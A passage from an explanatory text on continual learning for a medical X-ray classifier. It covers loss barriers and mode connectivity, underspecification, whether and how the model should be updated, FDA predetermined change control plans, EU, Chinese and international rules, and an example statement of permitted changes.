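Researchers often ask a more useful question about two versions, which is whether the loss rises on the straight line between them. If θ_A and θ_B are their parameters, the point a fraction λ of the way along the line is (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at its ends:

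B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of { L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }

In the one-parameter example with a = 0, the barrier between −1 and 1 is 1, the height of the ridge. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the two versions linearly mode connected, where "mode" means a trained solution.

For the X-ray classifier, the manufacturer would blend each pair of matching weights from v0 and v12 at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then test all eleven networks, without further training, on the same labelled X-rays. Suppose the loss is 0.30 for v0 and 0.26 for v12. A straight line between these two losses passes through 0.28 at the midpoint. If the measured loss there is 0.41, and the gap is no larger at any other λ, the barrier is 0.13.

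Published studies measure the barrier in different ways. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measured the error rate instead of the loss at 30 points along the line, subtracted the plain average of the two ends, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used steps of one tenth and a random sample of 512 cases. It also looked for the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, because a dip elsewhere can hide a bump when the measurement uses only the two ends.

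Two networks that give identical answers can have a barrier between them because their units are in a different order. In the two-shadow example, the weights into h₁ are (1, −1) before the swap and (−1, 1) after it. Halfway along the line between the two networks, the weights into both h₁ and h₂ are (0, 0), so the blended network gives every X-ray a score of 0. The loss, measured as the mean squared error over the four possible X-rays, is 0 at both ends of the line and 0.5 in the middle.

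A version trained onwards from v0 usually inherits its order of units, but two networks trained separately almost never share one. Software can try to match their units before checking for a barrier. *BUMP* (2026) reports that an early matching method, Git Re-Basin, removed barriers only in networks with one type of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width, and that later work extended it to other types of normalisation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that transformers, the networks behind language models, have symmetries beyond the swapping of units. A barrier that remains after matching may therefore mean only that the software missed a symmetry.

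Normalisation can also produce a false barrier. Many image networks rescale each layer's output using a mean and standard deviation stored during training. Averaging the stored values from v0 and v12 doesn't generally give the right ones for a blend of the two networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) recomputed these values with an extra pass over the data for each set of weights they tested.

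The barrier also depends on which X-rays the manufacturer uses to measure it. The line from v0 to v12 may be flat on this year's patients but have a barrier on the patients from the validation study, so it makes sense to test on both groups.

### Curved paths between separately trained networks

Researchers long pictured the loss of a neural network as a landscape with many isolated valleys. Garipov and colleagues tested this with pairs of image networks trained from different random weights. They joined each pair by a path with a bend, keeping the trained networks fixed as its end points. They trained the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path and adjusting the bend to lower the loss there. The table gives the highest test error they found on the straight line between the two networks and on a smooth curve between them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs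 in 10 and 100 classes, so random guessing gives errors of 90% and 99%.

| Network and photographs | Trained networks | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

On the straight line, the blended networks are useless or close to it. A single gentle curve avoids the ridge almost entirely.

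In the same year, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues reached the same result by another method in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018). They connected two trained networks with a chain of intermediate networks, then adjusted the chain to lower the loss along it, adding networks wherever the loss still rose. They trained ten networks of each design. Along the paths between deep networks, the error rose by less than 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and less than 3 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the minima are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

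Their explanation is that large networks have capacity to spare. In the two-shadow network, swapping h₁ and h₂ along a straight line destroys the score. With a third unit, h₃, whose outgoing weight is 0, the swap costs nothing:

1. h₃ takes on the incoming weights of h₂. The score doesn't change, because nothing h₃ does reaches it yet.
2. The outgoing weight moves gradually from h₂ to h₃. The two units respond identically, so the total stays the same.
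3. h₂, now silent, takes on the incoming weights of h₁, and the outgoing weight of h₁ moves over to it.
4. h₁, now silent in turn, takes on the old role of h₂ from h₃, which falls silent again.

The loss stays at zero throughout. In the experiments, too, the barriers shrank as the networks became wider and deeper.

These paths exist in the loss landscape, but an algorithm had to search for them with both endpoints known. A deployed classifier that keeps training is updated only to reduce its current loss, with no search for a path back to v0.

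### Training from a shared start

An updated model differs from these pairs because it begins where the previous version stopped. To test how much a shared start matters, Frankle and colleagues trained image networks for a while, made two copies of each, finished training the copies with the images in different random orders, and measured the barrier between the results. When the copies separated at the very start of training, the error on the line between them rose to the level of guessing in all but the smallest network. When they separated later, the barrier vanished. On CIFAR-10, the split had to come after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 and 1.5% for a VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it had to come after 16% for one network and 20% for another.

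The copies that separated later also had less training time to move apart, so the researchers repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with full-length training after the split and the learning rate reset to its starting value, and found the same barriers.

v0 has completed its training by release, so on this evidence further training in a different random order should leave it in the same region. But both copies in these experiments learned from the same images, so the experiments do not cover a deployed product, where the data change too.

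In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) changed the training data. In one test, they took a ResNet-50 trained to classify everyday photographs and fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) to recognise five conditions in 50,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Two networks fine-tuned this way had no barrier between them. Two networks trained on the X-rays from random weights had a clear barrier between them, even if both started from the same random weights. Networks fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures, such as photographs, clip art and quick drawings, also appeared to share a basin.

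A smaller result from Neyshabur and colleagues bears directly on continued learning. They compared the best and last versions of a network from the same X-ray training run, where the last version had begun to overfit its training images. They found a small barrier between the two versions when the network was trained from random weights, but none when it was fine-tuned.

This is good news for a manufacturer whose classifier started from a well-trained network, as many do, but the comparisons were mostly between two fine-tuned networks, and the original network could not read X-rays, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to v0. Staying in a basin also doesn't protect old performance. When Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, fine-tuned models for collapsed lung on X-rays from a second hospital, the c-statistic at the first hospital fell by an average of 0.176, though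 they did not measure barriers.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two versions can also score equally well on every available test and still behave differently with other patients. Suppose the X-ray score is

score = w²x₁ − w·x₂

where x₁ is 1 if there is a pale patch, which means disease, and x₂ is 1 if the patient has a pacemaker. If no patient in the training or test data has a pacemaker, x₂ is always 0 and the second term never matters. The settings w = −1 and w = 1 then both classify every test patient correctly.

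For a new patient with a pale patch and a pacemaker, the version with w = −1 gives a score of 2 and flags the disease, while the version with w = 1 gives 0 and misses it. For a healthy patient with a pacemaker, the first version gives 1, a false alarm, and the second gives −1 and clears the patient. Nothing in the data favoured either behaviour, so the starting point determined which one the product got.

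This is usually called underspecification, a term from a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues. Training can produce any of many models that do equally well on the training data and the test but differ in ways that matter in use. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this, so the manufacturer needs cases on which those models give different results.

A few such cases in the test may not be enough. If 1% of diseased patients have a pacemaker, a month's 200 confirmed cases will include about two. If a new version misses both, where v0 found them, the number of cases detected falls from 180 to 178 and the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.89. That drop is well within the 3 points the manufacturer allows, although the product now misses every diseased patient with a pacemaker.

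Juneja and colleagues found a real case of this among 100 text classifiers. All began as the same copy of BERT, a language network from Google, and learned from the same data set, MNLI, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers measured the barrier between every pair of models and clustered the models by barrier height. This gave two groups, of 88 and 12 models, with low barriers inside each group and higher ones between them.

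The groups scored almost the same on ordinary test sentences, averaging 84.4% and 83.9% correct, but the larger group did much better on a special test called HANS, averaging 30.1% against the smaller group's 9.6%. HANS uses pairs such as "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse", which contain the same words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Models in the smaller group mostly ignored word order and answered "follows" whenever the words were the same. Matching the units did not remove the barrier, although the software may have missed a better match.

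More training did not reliably help either. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the edge of the weaker group sometimes moved to the stronger group late in training, but those near the middle of the weaker group became more firmly settled there. Of the evidence here, this is the closest to the two valleys in the one-parameter example, and it comes from a network with about 110 million parameters.

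This finding may not extend far. The half-point difference on the ordinary test was consistent, so that test did show a slight sign of the problem. For duplicate questions, the special test separated the groups by only 1.2 points. RoBERTa, a network of the same design with longer pretraining, showed no clear groups. The experiment also compared separately trained models, whereas an update would have to move a single model from the first group to the second.

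Models in the same basin can also behave differently. The larger BERT group had low barriers between models, but their scores on the special test varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The chest X-ray networks that Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned had no barrier between them. For one of the five conditions, two of these networks were right 76.3% and 76.1% of the time. Yet exactly one was right on 4,085 X-rays, slightly more than the 3,962 that both got wrong. On an easier condition, where both scored 88.3%, exactly one was right on 1,153 X-rays and both were wrong on 3,732.

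### Larger models and repeated updates

Work from 2025 and 2026 on larger networks mostly supports the earlier results. Much of it comes from research on merging models by averaging their weights, which works only if no loss barrier lies between them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a little and keeps them in the pretrained model's basin, while training from random weights leads to separate regions. *Task Vector Descent* (2026), which covers repeatedly fine-tuned language models, makes a weaker claim. It suggests that a long shared training history makes it more plausible, but does not guarantee, that the loss stays flat along the straight line between versions.

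For networks trained separately, much of the barrier between them seems to come from symmetry. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight-line connections typically fail between raw parameters but often appear once researchers account for the symmetries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) accounted for them in independently trained image and language models with up to about a billion parameters, and found working networks along the line between the aligned models. These results weaken the case that separately trained networks occupy isolated minima, but they do not show that the aligned models give the same answers.

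Few studies measure barriers in a model that learns one task after another. *FreeMOCA* (2026) measures them in a malware classifier that learns new classes over time. On its two datasets, the first update produced barriers of 0.26 and 0.15 between the old and new versions. On the second dataset, later barriers fell to about 0.001. But FreeMOCA is a training method designed to keep successive versions connected, so barriers may be higher with ordinary updates. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested four other training methods on a detector of AI-generated images. It measured accuracy on old and new tasks along the line between successive versions, and some points on that line had better overall accuracy than either version.

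Both studies compare neighbouring versions, and a manufacturer needs to know about v0. Small barriers between neighbours do not add up to a small barrier over a year. Consider a loss with two parameters:

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²

The loss has its minima on a circle of radius 1. Suppose each monthly update moves the model 30 degrees round the circle. Halfway along the straight line between consecutive versions, the loss is 0.0045, which is too small to notice, so every monthly check would pass. After six updates, the model is directly opposite v0, and the line between them passes through the centre of the circle, where the loss is 1. The manufacturer therefore also has to measure the loss along the line from v0 to the current version.

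### Is "local minimum" the right term?

The circle also illustrates a serious objection to the picture of separate valleys. None of its points is a strict local minimum, because a small step along the circle leaves the loss unchanged. Large networks are probably more like the circle than the two valleys, since they usually have the level valley floors along which training noise moves the parameters. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes the solutions of separate training runs as rarely isolated and lying within large connected regions of low loss. On this view, it is inaccurate to warn a manufacturer that its classifier may fall into a different local minimum.

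The objection is largely right about the geometry. However, *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the theoretical results apply only to particular kinds of network and that no general theorem covers deep ones. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that earlier path-finding methods do not work reliably across designs for independently trained networks, and proposes a new one. The answer also depends on how a basin is defined. If curved paths between solutions are allowed, nearly all good solutions of a large network could belong to a single basin. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore require that straight lines connect the solutions in a basin, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) stresses the same distinction. Under this stricter definition, separate basins exist, and BERT models settled in different ones.

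The objection is only partly reassuring about a product's safety, because it also shows that a model can move from one good solution to another without the loss rising, and the solutions along the way do not all behave alike. Draxler and colleagues found that, for the deep networks they connected, at most 70% of the images one network got wrong were also misclassified by the other. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network at one end of a curve with those of a network partway along it. By 40% of the way, the pair did as well as two independently trained networks, which could happen only if the two were making different mistakes. Juneja and colleagues also traced a curved path between a BERT model that used word order and one that ignored it. Along the path, the loss on ordinary sentences stayed almost level, while the loss on the special test rose to a peak.

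Further training can change how a model treats patients outside the test set while its score on the test set stays the same. This can happen whether the model crosses a barrier, as in the one-parameter example, or moves along level ground. A barrier between v0 and the current version is a reason to look more closely, once the manufacturer has ruled out reordered units and wrong normalisation values. Closer checks are still needed when the line is flat, because the two fine-tuned chest X-ray networks had a flat line between them and still disagreed on thousands of patients' images.

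## Deciding in advance what may change, and what regulators accept

A manufacturer can rule out all of these changes by freezing the model at release, so it has to decide whether the product needs to learn at all. If it does, the manufacturer should decide before the first update what training may change, because it will be tempting later to set limits that fit whatever the model has become. The plan has to cover how often the model learns, whether every hospital gets the same version, and which parameters may change. Regulators then determine how much of that plan the manufacturer can carry out without a new application.

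### Does the product need to learn at all?

A frozen model can perform worse at a new hospital than one updated on local data, as Wu and colleagues found with networks that detect collapsed lung. They trained the networks on X-rays from three American hospitals and tested each network at the other two, where the c-statistic was up to 0.18 lower. Fine-tuning on 5,000 X-rays from the new hospital raised the c-statistic in all six pairings, by 0.075 on average. The gain varied widely, with one network going from 0.645 to 0.883 and another only from 0.823 to 0.835.

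Since the benefit varies so much, it makes sense to estimate it first. The manufacturer can retrain a copy of v0 on recent X-rays in its own laboratory and compare the two on patients who were not in either model's training data. If the copy is hardly better, the product can stay locked. There may also be a simpler repair than retraining. When new scanner software has changed the brightness of the images, for example, the manufacturer can correct it before the images reach the model.

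Some products can't do their job without learning. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow cite wearable and implanted devices that detect abnormal heart rhythms or low blood sugar, or predict epileptic seizures. These devices can adjust to one person's body and keep adjusting as it changes. This reason for learning doesn't apply to the X-ray classifier, which is usually used on each patient only once or twice and checks everyone for the same disease.

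### In steps or continuously?

Continuous learning gives up a fixed, testable version in exchange for faster updates, which are useful only if the correct answers arrive quickly and change quickly. An artificial arm gets feedback from its wearer within seconds. The X-ray classifier gets 200 confirmed disease cases a month, or about seven a night, and if confirmation takes three months, each nightly update learns from X-rays taken three months earlier.

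Seven cases are also far too few to judge a version by. With a sensitivity of 0.90, v0 would detect all seven patients on 48% of nights, and a version whose sensitivity had dropped to 0.80 would still do so on 21% of nights. A classifier that updated every night would go through about thirty versions in a month, so a month of evidence would include only one night from each version.

*Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, a paper on remote monitoring of heart safety in clinical trials, suggests a compromise in which a device may learn from data and human feedback in a low-risk setting, but the manufacturer should freeze the model once its training is acceptable, until the next planned version. This seems the better default for most diagnostic products, since they lose little by waiting.

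### One version for everyone, or one for each hospital?

Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish two ways a learning product can vary. It can change over time ("diachronic evolution"), and its copies can differ from each other at the same moment ("synchronic variation"), so that the same X-ray can get different answers in Boston and Chicago. They argue that the debate about regulation has focused on change over time and underestimated the differences between sites.

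If the model learns separately at each hospital, there are more versions to check and fewer cases to check each one against. Monthly updates at twenty hospitals produce 240 versions a year instead of 12, and each hospital supplies only about ten of the 200 confirmed disease cases a month. The rule of thumb for a validation study is 100 to 200 cases, so validating one local version would take 10 to 20 months of patients, but the hospital would replace that version after a month.

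Hatherley and Sparrow add that having more copies makes it more likely that one goes badly wrong and undermines confidence in the rest. If each copy had a 1% chance of serious failure in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure among twenty would be 18%. Doctors who work at several hospitals would also have to learn how far to trust each copy.

Federated learning can avoid this variation. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own X-rays, keeps the images, and sends the parameter changes to a central computer, which combines them into one new model and sends it to every hospital. But the hospitals need suitable computers and data in a common format, and some of the variation returns if they preprocess their images differently. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that for implants, the necessary data connection also creates privacy risks and could let hackers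 in.

Using one version at every hospital may be worse for some patients. Wu and colleagues found that retraining their collapsed-lung models for a new hospital made them less accurate at the original one, with the c-statistic falling from 0.878 to 0.610 in the worst case. That loss does a great deal of harm if the manufacturer sends the retrained model to every hospital, but little if each hospital keeps its own copy, because the original hospital then doesn't use the retrained one. This is the strongest evidence here for local versions, although training on both hospitals' X-rays together might have produced one model that worked well at each.

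Hatherley and Sparrow consider the choice between local versions and a common one partly ethical. Local versions can leave patients at one hospital with worse care than patients at another, while with a common version a particular group may not get the model that would serve it best. A manufacturer could also keep the network the same everywhere and let each hospital adjust only the threshold or the calibration, which the hospital can check with far less data.

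### Which parts may change?

The threshold is a single number. Moving it does not change how the model ranks patients, so it cannot help if the model now ranks them badly.

Calibration changes what a score means. If 30% of patients with a score of 0.30 have the disease, the model is well calibrated at that score. A common correction works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

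A patient with the faint shadow described earlier had a 31% chance of disease when 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, and a 63% chance when 300 did. The overall odds of disease had risen from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.86. With a = ln 3.86 = 1.35 and b = 1, the formula turns 0.31 into 0.63, the same result retraining would have given. The model's weights don't change, and the manufacturer can undo the adjustment by subtracting 1.35. This works only if the disease has become more common but still looks the same.

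Retraining the last layer goes further. A ResNet-18 reduces each X-ray to 512 numbers, or features, and its last layer uses 512 weights and one constant to turn them into a single score. Retraining these 513 parameters can change how much each feature counts, but it can't create a new one. If none of the features distinguishes an implant from diseased tissue, the earlier layers need retraining too.

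| Part | What changes | What it can correct | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 number | Too many missed patients or too many false alarms | Improving one makes the other worse |
| Calibration | 2 numbers | Scores that no longer match the frequency of disease | Wrong if the appearance of the disease has changed |
| Last layer | 513 parameters | Features that have become more or less informative | The old balance suited earlier patients |
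| All weights | About 11 million parameters | New kinds of image or disease | Forgetting, and changes that the test set doesn't reveal |
| Architecture | The number, size or type of layers | Limits of the network itself | No continuity with v0 |

A change of architecture is best treated as a new model. The new weights have no counterparts in v0, so there is no straight line between the two networks to test. If the architecture stays the same, it is sensible to change only the smallest part that corrects the fault. Even a small change can have a large effect. For example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 changes one number but might make the classifier miss most of the patients it should flag.

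### The case for locking and the case for adaptation

People who favour locking base their case on the evidence that a regulator has seen. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the worry that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed, putting its safety and effectiveness in doubt.

Hatherley and Sparrow, who are sympathetic to learning systems, describe several ways this could happen. In one well-known case, a system for predicting deaths learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern was in the data, but acting on it would have endangered those patients. Developers have a chance to find such an error in a locked model before release, but in a learning system it may first appear when the product is already in use. Sabotage can also affect more patients in a learning system. An attacker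 who manipulates the input to a locked model can spoil single answers, while one who slips false cases into a learning model's training data can affect every later patient.

The argument for adaptation is that locking doesn't keep patients safe either. Wu and colleagues cite a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic, which performed much worse in a new hospital than its developer had reported. Hatherley and Sparrow add that approving only locked systems would severely limit what machine learning could do for patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, focuses more on delay, warning that regulatory bottlenecks would hold back improvements if manufacturers couldn't get planned changes authorised in advance.

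Defenders of locking can argue that most of this supports retraining and testing a new version, not letting the product learn unsupervised. That argument is convincing for the X-ray classifier and Epic's sepsis model, but less so for an implant that has to adapt to one wearer. It also leaves out the work of getting a new version approved. When Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024, a change to an authorised model generally required a new submission with most of the original burden, so a manufacturer could have a better version ready and still keep selling the old one.

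Approving changes in advance is an attempt to meet both concerns, but it also has critics. Hatherley and Sparrow object that the FDA's 2019 proposal gave little indication of how anyone would monitor performance, and even suggested that manufacturers might do it themselves. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, points out that a gradual decline in performance isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. Both criticisms concern what happens after a change, so improving the written plan does not answer them.

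### What a predetermined change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the changes a manufacturer plans to make to a product and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved high-risk device generally requires a supplementary application, but a change that follows the plan does not, provided the device remains safe and effective.

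The FDA set out its recommendations in detail in December 2024. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the device should then have. For the X-ray classifier, one entry might be "retrain all weights on new X-rays from the scanner models used in the validation study".
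- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria that the manufacturer fixes beforehand, and it links every change in the description to a particular test.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. Retraining might help patients at new hospitals and harm those at old ones, for instance, so the protocol would need a test on X-rays from the old ones.

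The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Suitable changes include retraining on the same kind of input to improve performance, supporting another make of scanner, and using the device in a particular subgroup of the approved population. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could not turn the chest classifier into a detector of wrist fractures.

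A manufacturer doesn't have to make the changes it has planned, but if it does, it must follow the plan. A departure from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. The FDA's examples of a departure include failed retraining and failure to meet the performance criteria, so a manufacturer should not release an update that misses its target.

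The 2024 guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". The FDA says it will consider plans for such changes in light of the device's benefits and risks and the agency's own experience with automatic changes. It suggests that manufacturers define boundaries or "guardrails" for the range of automatic updates, and recommends that they discuss their plans with the agency before applying. As with the earlier idea of a reasonable envelope, the manufacturer still has to propose how wide these boundaries should be.

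The plan must state whether every device gets the same update or updates differ between hospitals or patients. If they differ, the manufacturer describes the local conditions that justify a local change. The manufacturer also gives the expected frequency of updates, which can range from once a year or less to continuous. Wu and colleagues had described retraining for a single site as not allowed under the 510(k) route, the usual one for devices of moderate risk, so the plan at least gives manufacturers a way to propose such retraining.

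On the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a PCCP, the law requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared, without any changes made under the plan. This prevents a series of updates from becoming the standard for the next product. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission, that version can become the new standard.

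In August 2025 the FDA reissued the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which applies to all three main routes to the American market. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, and explains when a change still requires a new submission. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the guidance keeps the three parts of a plan, and an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". The details above on automatic and local changes come from the 2024 edition, so a manufacturer should check them against the current text.

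### Later FDA documents

Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on PCCPs for medical devices in general among the FDA's priorities for 2026. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images.

That paper sets no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it as a framework for dialogue, with comments open until 19 October 2026. The paper warns that these devices may continue to adjust after deployment. It also lists as a risk that many of them are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that usually comes from another company, so the manufacturer may have to monitor that model as well as its own. If the supplier trains the foundation model further, the medical product can drift even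 if its manufacturer changes nothing. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the head of the FDA's digital health centre confirmed in an interview that the goal is formal guidance.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act deals with learning after release in several places, and Article 15 covers feedback loops. The developer of a high-risk system that continues to learn must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. This article would apply to the blood pressure program described earlier, whose correct alarms look false once doctors have treated the patients. Retraining it on ordinary hospital records without accounting for who received treatment would be hard to defend.

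Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is, broadly, a change that the developer did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment under Article 43(4). If the developer determined changes to a learning system in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation, they do not count as substantial.

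This looks much like an American PCCP, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the developer must give about planned changes. The Act's "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which handles changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices for the European market. A planned update to the X-ray classifier could therefore satisfy the AI Act and still need the notified body's attention under device law.

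The same analysis treats the FDA's plan as the most developed example available. It seems reasonable for a manufacturer that sells in both markets to write one plan in the detail the FDA expects and include it in the European documentation. The EU has revised the Act's timetable since adopting it, so the manufacturer also has to check when these duties start to apply to its type of product.

### China and the international draft

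Under China's rule, an update counts as major if retraining produces a statistically significant change in performance. As worded, this includes improvements. The advantage of this rule is that the classification depends on how the product performs instead of what the manufacturer intended.

Its weakness is that significance depends on the number of patients as well as on the size of the change. Suppose the manufacturer tests the old and new versions on separate groups of 200 patients with the disease. A fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85 would not be significant at the usual 5% level, although it is well over the 3 points the manufacturer allows. With 20,000 patients in each group, a fall from 0.90 to 0.89 would be significant. A manufacturer that tests carefully could therefore report more major changes than a less careful one, unless the regulator also controls how many patients are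 tested.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators try to align their approaches, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* on 7 April 2026. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and it does not imply convergence of national rules. It acknowledges that adaptive models may need considerations beyond those it covers. Its most useful point for a learning product is that a manufacturer should be able to trace which training data produced which version, which it describes as especially important for models that adapt where they are in use. The risks it lists include missing version control and a decline caused by changes in another company's general-purpose model.

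### What manufacturers do in practice

The FDA had authorised fewer than 100 AI devices in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *AEGIS* gives a total of more than 1,500 as of June 2026.

Very few of the earlier devices were retrained after release. Wu and colleagues reviewed 567 FDA authorisations up to July 2023, covering 416 devices. Manufacturers had updated 101 of these devices at least once, but reported retraining the model on new data for only six. For three of the six, they gave some indication of how much data they had used. One, a program that uses ultrasound images to estimate how well the heart pumps, had received 30% more training data, from three ultrasound devices and two clinical sites.

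Most of the updates added marketable features. Manufacturers added a prediction task to 55 devices; for example, a program for wrist fractures was extended to ankles and elbows. Another 21 devices accepted new kinds of input, and manufacturers reported changing the model's design in 13. The median time between successive authorisations was 17 months. Wu and colleagues think manufacturers have a stronger economic incentive to market new features than to improve the original model, and they point to the cost of data, labels, computing and regulation.

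The figure of six is probably too low. The documents for another 22 devices mention changes to the model without explaining them, with phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements", and some of these changes may have involved retraining. Changes that didn't need a new submission wouldn't appear in the documents. Even if all 22 devices had been retrained, the total would be 28 of 416, or 7%.

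The count also ends before the FDA completed its guidance on PCCPs, but later evidence suggests that manufacturers have been slow to use them. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most manufacturers of AI devices were not using a PCCP between 2023 and 2025. The researchers consider this a missed opportunity to improve performance.

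Fibresolve is a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers retrained it under a PCCP that the FDA had authorised with the original product. No patient appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The fixed overall targets protect well against gradual decline, but the subgroup comparison protects less over many updates because the previous version changes each time.

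Fibresolve is a locked device that changes in steps, which appears to be normal. Hatherley and Sparrow wrote in 2022 that regulators had so far approved only locked medical AI. *AEGIS* still describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation, with controlled validation for any change. "Generally" allows for exceptions, so this doesn't settle whether the FDA has authorised any device that learns continuously. A manufacturer that wants to sell one is unlikely to find an established precedent.

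### A statement of permitted changes for the X-ray classifier

The decisions fit on one page. *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (2022), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is a non-binding guide with a checklist for manufacturers and regulators. It covers both static models and those that learn continuously or in increments. The example statement below is organised around four processes within the guide's scope: design and development, verification and validation, change, and post-market surveillance. The statement's contents are invented, including the lower limit for specificity, which allows the same 3-point fall as the limit for sensitivity. The reference set is a collection of labelled X-rays that the manufacturer keeps out of all training.

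| Process | Subject | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Intended use | The program sorts chest X-rays into "disease" and "no disease" for the patient population in the validation study. |
| | Learning | The manufacturer trains at most one new version a month. A version never changes its own parameters during use. |
| | Sites | All hospitals use the same version. |
| | Parameters | Training may change any weight. The threshold and calibration may change only as part of a new version. The architecture stays the same. |
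| | Training data | The manufacturer uses only confirmed diagnoses that hospitals reached without relying on the program's answers, and includes X-rays from earlier periods. |
| Verification and validation | Overall limits | On the reference set, sensitivity is at least 0.87 and specificity at least 0.82. |
| | Comparison | The manufacturer compares every new version with v0 as well as with the version in use. |
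| | Subgroups | The manufacturer also reports results by hospital, by scanner model and for patients with implants. |
| Change | Release | A named person accepts or refuses each version. A version that fails any test stays out of use. |
| | New scanners | The manufacturer adds a scanner model only after a separate test on X-rays from it. |
| | Information | Hospitals learn of each update before they receive it, and every result shows the version number. |
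| Post-market surveillance | Monitoring | Each month, the manufacturer runs v0 and the version in use on the same recent patients. |
| | Return | The manufacturer keeps v0 and every released version, so that it can restore any of them. |

Suppose one of the twenty hospitals treats many patients with pacemakers and asks for a version trained on its own X-rays. The statement doesn't allow this. The manufacturer can include the hospital's X-rays in the training data for the next common version, or it can apply for a revised plan that permits a local version. It would then have to explain in the application how it would test a model for a hospital that confirms about ten cases of the disease a month.

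## Limiting how far training can move the model

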